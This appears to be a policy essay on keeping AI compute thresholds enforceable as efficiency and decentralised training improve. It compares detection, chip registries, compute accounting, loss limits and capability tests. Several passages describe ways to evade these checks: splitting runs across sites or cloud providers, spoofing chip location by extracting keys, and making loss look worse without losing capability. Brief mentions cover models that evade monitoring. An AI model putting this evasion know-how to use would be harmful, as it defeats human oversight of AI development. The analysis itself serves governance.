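Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov describe a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^28 operations on 10 GW, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025). Each site would use 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity at an existing gas power station, and 4,800 km of fibre would join the sites in a ring. The chips would take about five seconds to process each batch, and the sites would then exchange results in under a quarter of a second. Even if none of the exchange overlapped with computing, it would add at most five days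 to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Sevilla and Troynikov still expect companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power. More links mean more failures, and fibre that crosses state lines needs permits from many authorities. A future training method might also need faster communication than a multi-site network can provide. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* likewise notes that companies plan several multi-gigawatt sites by 2030, although Google DeepMind has already trained across campuses.

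Splitting a training run this way hardly affects detection, because even the smallest of the 23 sites would draw thirty times as much power as a site must draw for satellites to find it. But it makes operations harder to count, because a meter at one campus records only that campus's share of the run. To tell whether the run has crossed a threshold, an inspector has to add up readings from every site, and the sites may be in different countries.

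### What splitting does to the energy signal

A run split among many small sites is a different matter. Suppose that a run would draw power P at one site, and that splitting it into n groups multiplies the compute it needs by a waste factor w. If each group has its own site:

total power = P × w

power at each site = P × w ÷ n

Epoch AI estimates from the results of Charles and colleagues that training with eight groups instead of one takes about 1.5 times as much compute. For the largest model that Charles and colleagues fully tuned, the figure was nearer 1.3. If compute keeps growing at the rate that gives 1.5, each doubling of the number of groups adds about 15%, and 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as one. With eight groups, total power rises by half, but each site draws only 19% of the power that a single site would need for the whole run. Every further doubling cuts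 the load at each site by a little over 40%.

Splitting a training run across sites makes it harder to detect by observing individual buildings but easier to detect from totals, because the run needs more chips and electricity than it would at a single site. Satellite images therefore become weaker evidence and sales records stronger. Electricity statistics help less than sales records, because even a large increase in demand does not show up in a region's total when it is spread over many places.

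As performance per watt improves, a given training run needs fewer sites to keep each one below a fixed detection limit. Using fewer sites also wastes less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 each year, the number of sites needed falls by about 29% a year.

When training is split across sites, the chips inside each group still train in step, so the group's power should still rise and fall, though perhaps more slowly. A step took about 40 seconds in Covenant-72B and about 23 in INTELLECT-1, both too slow for Kimpson and colleagues' detector in its present form. Pauses to exchange updates should create a second cycle, about every 21 minutes in Covenant-72B, unless the groups train while they communicate, as Google's now do. Nobody appears to have published power recordings from a low-communication run.

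Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips even better than pretraining does, because chips that generate responses need only occasional copies of the updated model. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a training run in which more than 800 groups of chips generated responses for a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating responses used four times as much compute as training on them. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute, the part of a run that needs its chips in one place shrinks.

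### How far small sites could go

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated such runs and found that a developer could exceed existing compute thresholds using only clusters too small to require registration under any proposal, but at steeply rising cost. Nobody has trained this way near that scale. The largest run in the table above used 20 groups, and the waste factor was measured with only eight. With hundreds of groups, the waste factor might grow faster than the trend, or more slowly, since Charles and colleagues found that it shrinks as models grow.

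Epoch AI found that the compute used in internet training runs had grown from a low base by about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and that it would match the frontier in about five and a half years if both trends held. Growth may since have slowed. At 20-fold a year, the record would have risen from Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10^23 operations in March to more than 4 × 10^24 by December, but no internet run announced since March appears to come close.

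Whether the growth can continue depends on how many chips such projects can attract. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. At that rate, it would perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold. Volunteers with ordinary hardware could not easily repeat this for AI, because in runs like Covenant-72B every group must hold a full copy of the model. Renting the eight chips each group needed costs about $50 an hour, according to Cruz.

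A secret developer could not recruit strangers, so it would also have to buy more chips than a single-site run needs and find buildings and trustworthy staff for every location. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats hidden, scattered collections of chips as a separate problem for inspectors, one that whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies could help with. Those methods become more useful as a project employs more people. Data is a smaller obstacle, since moving it between sites would not slow a project much. For example, the 1.1 trillion tokens used to train Covenant-72B take up less than 5 terabytes at four bytes each.

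### Consequences for governments

Kryś and colleagues are most concerned about what they call compute structuring, in which a customer divides one training run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees the whole. Providers could look for unusual traffic between their data centres and a rival's, but only if they shared information. Kryś and colleagues think identity checks on customers and workload monitoring are not advancing fast enough to prevent this.

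Even when authorities know about a decentralised training run, they may be unable to stop it. Covenant-72B used a public blockchain to coordinate at least 70 participants over the course of the run, and they could join and leave freely. It had no single operator whom a government could order to switch it off. The run still had weak points, because participants exchanged updates through the storage service of one company, Cloudflare, and a central validator chose which updates to use. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training project had yet become fully decentralised, though some developers were aiming for this.

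They also argue that governments should keep controlling chips. Low-communication training changes where chips can be located but does not reduce the number a developer needs. Large companies can also adopt any improvement in these methods, so they will probably stay ahead, and export controls on chips will remain useful. Banning decentralised training may also sacrifice some benefits. Hospitals or carmakers could train a model jointly without sharing private data, and cheap, collectively owned models might limit the power of a few companies.

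Ansari cites a more sceptical researcher, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This objection would be strong if developers could train frontier models on any computers, but all the runs described here used specialised AI chips. A handful of companies make these chips, and governments can track them without controlling every computer. However, Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade.

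## Ways to keep a compute rule enforceable as efficiency rises

Efficient chips, better algorithms and split runs weaken a compute rule in different ways, so a fix for one may not work for another. The table shows this for the main proposals.

| Repair | If performance per watt doubles | If algorithms improve | If a run is split over sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to follow capability | More of the covered runs become too small to see | Works if revised often | Even less to see at each site |
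| Tie the threshold to the largest run | Works while the largest runs grow faster than efficiency | Misses strong models from smaller runs | Works for declared runs |
| Register chips | Works if the register records speed and memory | Has to cover ever smaller holdings | Works |
| Verify work at known sites | Works, but the accounts have to be more exact | Has to rule out ever smaller runs | Needs evidence from every site |
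| Limit pretraining loss | Works for declared models | Works for pretraining only | Works for declared models |
| Test capabilities | Works for declared models | Works for declared models | Works for declared models |
| Limit the share of compute spent on research | The permitted share has to keep falling | Slows the improvement | Works if rented chips count |

### Changing the number

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to update its threshold but gives no formula. Erben and colleagues compared three ways of doing it. An automatic rule could set the threshold at, for example, a tenth of the largest known training run. Scheduled reviews would let regulators consult companies and experts before each change. A permanent expert body could monitor developments and change the threshold whenever necessary. They tentatively prefer the permanent body, because its staff would come to understand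 in detail how compute relates to capability, and they suggest formal reviews twice a year. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold meant to last six months must allow for the largest runs to double.

Regulators have reasons both to lower and to raise the threshold. Training a model with the same abilities takes fewer operations each year as algorithms improve, which is a reason to lower it. But regulators have limited staff, and a low threshold covers more models than they can examine. The number of models covered is very uncertain. When Erben and colleagues extrapolated the number above 10^25 operations to dates between August 2025 and August 2026, their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. A lower threshold would also cover models that raise little concern. For example, a threshold of 10^24 would cover the open Marin run. Erben and colleagues therefore treat lowering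 the threshold as a last resort, and note that regulators might need a second condition, such as a development date, to exclude old models.

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would catch a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That is within the range of 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues think a regulator should examine.

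Such a relative threshold also works well with efficient chips. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year and performance per watt grows 1.4-fold, the power needed for a run at the threshold roughly triples every year, which makes the run easier to detect. But it misses a developer who matches last year's best model with a twentieth of the compute of this year's largest run, which Erben and colleagues consider its most serious flaw. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies rarely publish. A leading company could exploit this by announcing a run of 10^28 operations, which would raise the threshold to 10^27 and exempt its own and its rivals' smaller models from the law. And if leading developers keep their runs below 10^26 operations, as Kaplan says Anthropic mostly has, the threshold may stop rising.

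Lowering the threshold to follow capability creates a dilemma for anyone who relies on finding sites from outside. The smallest run that satellites can reliably find at one site is:

smallest visible run = detection limit × duration × operations achieved per joule

A 10 MW limit over 90 days, at the 4 × 10^11 operations per joule assumed earlier, corresponds to about 3 × 10^25 operations. That figure rises by a factor of about 1.4 a year as chips improve, whereas a threshold tied to a fixed capability has to fall three- to sixfold a year. If regulators set the capability threshold at 10^26 operations today, the two numbers will meet before the end of 2027, and the gap between them will then grow by a factor of four to eight every year. Within a year, regulators will therefore have to choose between a threshold that follows capability and one that outsiders can check by satellite.

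This matters little for a law that relies on declarations, but states that must verify each other's compliance with a ban need evidence other than buildings and power.

The way regulators count operations can also create a loophole. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and combines them as parts of one larger model. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest part, so the combined model would count as 10^25 operations, not 10^26. They acknowledge that a developer could hide operations this way, but they had seen no evidence that anyone would gain by it. Low-communication training makes the problem more pressing, because the longer a group trains its own copy of a model, the more its work resembles a separate run.

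### Counting chips instead of watts

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips and their supply chain instead of relying on detecting secret data centres, because several sites can work together as one, a hidden site may be hard to find, and only a few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also concluded that chip tracking still works at sizes where searching for data centres fails.

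A chip registry records who holds each AI chip and where. In the simplest version, which needs no new technology, governments declare their chips, and inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. For new chips, the record would start at the factory. Scher and Thiergart add that the task becomes easier if fewer countries hold large numbers of chips, which is one effect of export controls.

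A chip registry counts each chip once however little power it draws, so gains in performance per watt do not directly affect it. But newer chips are also faster, so the registry has to record each chip's performance. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes 32,500 H100s or about 13,000 Blackwell processors, so missing Blackwells leave more compute unaccounted for than the same number of missing H100s.

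Speed alone is also a poor measure, because generating text depends mainly on how fast a chip can read data from memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed but reads from memory about 20% faster. A registry that ranked chips by speed would count about seven H20s as one H100, although each H20 may be the better chip for inference. In April 2025 the United States began requiring export licenses for the H20 because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth. A limit on memory bandwidth would also go out of date more slowly than one on peak speed, because memory bandwidth has been improving more slowly.

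The harder problem is accounting for nearly every chip. A registry that covered 99% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would leave 200,000 untraced, enough for about six runs of 10^26 operations at once if each chip were as fast as an H100. To leave too few for even one run, the registry would have to cover more than 99.8%. Better algorithms raise the required coverage, because fewer missing chips are then enough to reach a given capability. Chips bought before the registry began are the most likely to be missing. Their share of the world's computing power will shrink, but whether they could be used to break a ban set at a fixed number of operations depends on how many of them there are.

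MIRI's draft treaty, which Scher co-wrote, would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered and monitored. The limit is this low because a developer could combine many small clusters. A single cluster of 16 H100s would need five years to perform the 10^24 operations above which the treaty bans training. Doing it in 90 days would take 325 H100s, or about forty clusters of 16 once the compute wasted by splitting the run is included. Covenant-72B, a smaller run on faster chips, already used 20 groups. To address better algorithms directly, the treaty also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Compliance with that ban is much harder to check than the number of chips, since a researcher can have an idea without any equipment.

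Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a five-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 500 km of the server. An owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a distant chip cannot appear to be nearby. Scher and Thiergart identify the key as the weak point. Anyone who extracts it can have another computer reply from the permitted place while the chip works elsewhere. These checks work equally well in a large building and in a garage, but they do not show whether chips at different places are training a model together.

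A more ambitious idea is to make each chip count its own operations. This would sidestep the uncertain link between energy and operations that limits power meters. Ansari compares three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip would each hold an allowance that shrinks with every computation and needs a licence to refill. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an H100.
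- A separate guarded processor would sit between the chip and the outside world and check everything that passes. It is easier to protect physically, but a single successful attack on it defeats the whole scheme, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
- Existing performance counters, which engineers use to find faults, could serve as a meter almost at once. They are the easiest to falsify, because their readings pass through software that the owner can reach.

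None of these has a working prototype fit for a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that development by leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work started now, that would mean mid-2032 at the earliest, when a 90-day run of 10^26 operations may need only about 5 MW. Ansari warns that chip production may also be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the meter.

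### Verifying what known chips do

A registry shows where chips are but not what their owners do with them. Baker and colleagues divide that use into declared and undeclared work. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer trained each declared model as it says, and that declared work accounts for all the computing time on chips in known data centres. They also have to make sure that no one has unregistered chips.

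Their proposal combines six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. Three are technical:

- Security features inside the chip would allow only approved software to start and would keep a record of the work.
- Devices on the network cables would copy the data passing between chips, and a secure computer would compare it with the declared work.
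- Sensors outside the chips would measure physical quantities such as power, while inspectors repeated samples of the declared work on a computer cluster that both sides trust.

The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible solution to every implementation problem they identified, including a range of cheating tactics. But they expect a determined state could evade the technical layers until much more research is done. The layers that depend on people are ready now, though nobody knows how effective they would be. The proposal covers thousands of chips working for months, so it fits a threshold of 10^26 operations much better than MIRI's threshold of 10^24.

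The technical layers lead to what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre logs its work, inspectors check samples of the log, and the owner then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours. Colossus 2 can supply nearly 2.4 billion in 90 days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 97% of them to rule one out. If xAI replaced every chip with one twice as efficient and kept the site's power the same, that share would rise to 98.5%. Power readings alone leave a larger gap than the remaining 1.5%, even under the best conditions that Kimpson and colleagues tested. A developer who splits a run over ten sites needs only a tenth as many unexplained hours at each, so inspectors have to add up the gaps across all of them.

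Scher and Thiergart think that one of the most promising alternatives is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could communicate at full speed internally, but its external link would carry little more than the text it reads and writes. That is enough to serve customers but not for ordinary training, in which groups must exchange huge gradients. Inspectors would have to check only the cables, not the software.

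Low-communication training has since narrowed the margin between training and inference traffic. If each of the 128 chips writes 1,000 tokens a second and a token takes two bytes, the group sends about 2 megabits a second. Each group in the Covenant-72B run sent 15.7 gigabits in every cycle of about 21 minutes, an average of 12 megabits a second. A limit set just above the inference traffic would have blocked that run, which sent about six times as much. But a group that trained at the same pace and sent its updates every two hours would fit under the limit. It would run about 180 training steps between exchanges, and Google DeepMind's researchers have gone up to 500 steps on small models. A larger model would be harder to fit because its updates grow with the number of parameters. Each group also has to receive the other groups' updates. The limit would do little against reinforcement learning,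 in which most chips send out only text.

People who know about a secret project can report it, and this evidence does not depend on watts, operations or cables. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year. A project known to 200 people would then have an 87% chance of exposure within the year, and one known to 20 would have an 18% chance. Splitting a run over many sites raises the number who know, while better algorithms and chips lower it, because a small cluster needs fewer technicians. AI systems that do more of the engineering would lower it further. Efficiency gains can therefore weaken the layers based on people too. Baker and colleagues note that these layers also depend on staff loyalty, and a state can select for loyalty and threaten those who talk.

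Absolute security may be the wrong standard for any of these devices. Ansari argues that treaty hardware should resemble the seals of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reveal tampering but don't make it impossible.

### The precedent of uranium enrichment

Nuclear inspectors have already faced a steep drop in the power needed for an activity they monitor, uranium enrichment. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 from about 0.7% in natural uranium to the 3 to 5% that reactors mostly use, or to around 90% for weapons. Early plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and takes about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment. Gas centrifuges, which spin the gas at very high speed, need about 50. France's diffusion plant at Tricastin could draw about 3,000 MW, roughly the output of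 three of the four reactors beside it. The centrifuge plant that replaced it draws on the order of 50 MW.

The change from diffusion to centrifuges matters even more for a small secret plant. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount from which a state might make one bomb. Producing it from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units. Doing that work over a year requires 1.4 MW by diffusion but about 30 kW by centrifuge, which is about as much power as the 16 H100s at which MIRI's treaty would start to monitor a cluster. Diffusion plants were also enormous because the process needs so many stages, while a centrifuge plant can fit in an ordinary industrial building or underground.

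Governments responded with inspections and controls on equipment and materials, rather than by looking harder for electricity use. From 1983, the safeguards approach agreed for commercial centrifuge plants gave inspectors unannounced access to the halls where the machines run. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed an Iraqi weapons programme that routine inspections had missed, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must declare where they make centrifuge rotors, report exports of specialised equipment, and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and test surfaces for traces of uranium. Supplier countries also restrict the sale of parts and materials.

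These methods have a mixed record. In October 2003 a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was diverted to Italy and searched, and Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. In 2002 an exile group revealed an enrichment plant that Iran had built at Natanz. Iran declared another, inside a mountain at Fordow, in 2009, after Western intelligence agencies had found it. Both plants were discovered before they had produced any material for a bomb, but Iran had been buying and copying centrifuge technology since the 1980s. Supply controls slowed Iran but did not stop it from learning to make the machines.

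The supply side of the comparison favours AI. Iran could build centrifuges in its own workshops, whereas no country can yet make leading AI chips without a handful of foreign suppliers. In most other respects AI is harder to control:

- Inspectors can weigh the uranium entering and leaving a plant, and a dishonest operator leaves particles on the walls. A computation leaves nothing to weigh or swab once the owner has deleted the records.
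- Physics fixes the amount of enrichment that a bomb needs. The number of operations a given AI capability needs falls every year.
- Centrifuges brought a gain of about fifty times over several decades. At current rates, chips and algorithms together cut the power needed for a fixed capability by that much in two to three years.
- Few businesses need uranium enrichment, but many thousands use AI chips for lawful work.
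- A thief can copy a trained model in minutes, while each bomb needs its own enriched uranium.

The precedent therefore supports shifting from monitoring power use to inspections and supply controls, but it doesn't show that those controls would still work as the target keeps shrinking.

### Limiting pretraining loss

Other proposals set aside the number of operations and regulate what the training achieves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

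perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2, which corresponds to a loss of 0.69, is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss on OpenAI's test falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, according to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Before passing an agreed limit, developers would have to reach a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. They would have little time to negotiate while loss is in that range, because it would cross the range in about seven weeks at the speed that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026.

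A loss limit does well on all three tests if developers report honestly. Loss doesn't depend on how much power a run drew or how many buildings it used. It also falls when pretraining algorithms improve, so a company cannot get around the limit by training more efficiently.

Loss per token is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If the total loss over a passage is 900 and the model splits it into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. With 1,300 tokens it is 0.69, and the model would appear to have reached Pachocki's range without being any better. Companies could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but they would still have to agree on a common test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

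Kaplan welcomed the proposal but set out three drawbacks. Loss doesn't capture progress from reinforcement learning, as the scores of GPT-4o and o3 show, and it can even rank models in the wrong order. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

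The second drawback is that a developer can cheat while giving up almost no capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's reply, explains that changes to the training method can make the loss look worse while the model stays just as capable. This is a serious disadvantage compared with a compute threshold, because a developer who cuts operations to stay below one normally gets a weaker model.

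Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and, according to 凤凰网, evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests placing outside auditors inside the companies, because many of the most capable models are never released. These measures would complement a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agree on publishing loss and on some form of shared limits, but disagree about whether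 those limits can rely heavily on loss.

### Testing capabilities

Capability tests address the concern behind compute thresholds most directly, and neither better chips nor better algorithms make them obsolete, but it is hard to use them to show that a model is *below* a limit. A model that fails a hard test is probably not dangerous in that respect, but if it passes every available test, it could be slightly or far above the limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this was already happening in early 2026. Developers had built harder tests to show that their models had not reached dangerous levels, and the models were starting to exhaust even METR's set of long tasks. Testers also have to give models enough compute, since AISI found that a small token budget hides much of what they can do.

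A regulator can test a model only after someone has trained it, which is too late to enforce a ban on training. Tests can therefore supplement a compute threshold but not replace it.

### Spending and shares of compute

Regulators could also base the rule on the company instead of the model. California already uses a revenue test for its heaviest duties, and a spending trigger would work in much the same way. A company that spends billions on AI research would remain covered even if none of its models took 10^26 operations to train. Spending also includes the experiments and failed attempts that a count of the final training run leaves out. A fixed sum buys more operations every year, though, and a spending rule depends on audited accounts, which exist for companies, but a government can keep a secret programme out of its published budget.

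A more detailed rule would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could prove that it had complied. It would log the chip-hours, type of work and person responsible for every job, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. Software and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, monitoring for misuse, and research that improves capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the result.

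In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. That initially cuts research compute to less than a third of its previous level, but capping the share doesn't limit the total. If the company's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as that of leading supercomputers did between 2019 and 2025, research compute will return to its previous level in about 16 months. Better performance per watt contributes to that growth, so regulators would have to lower the permitted share regularly or set a limit in chip-hours. Unlike a limit on the size of a single run, a limit on research compute should also slow the discovery of better algorithms, though Barnett's findings suggest that many useful ideas need little compute.

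The scheme depends on what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still slows progress when companies relabel their work to avoid it, and that reasonable experts would mostly agree on. The simplest such definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one that leaves companies free to spend compute on safety and on serving the public, but they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress.

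Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could withstand a company that wanted to cheat. With extra auditing measures, they estimate that the error would be about 6% even under strong pressure. That is accurate enough to tell a company that uses 20% of its compute for capabilities research from one that uses 66%, but not to enforce a threshold, because 6% of what a million H100s can do in 90 days is nearly 2 × 10^26 operations. The auditor's figures also cover only the compute the company reports. Work done on chips it rents through someone else would not appear in its logs, and the auditor would need a record of who holds those chips to find it.
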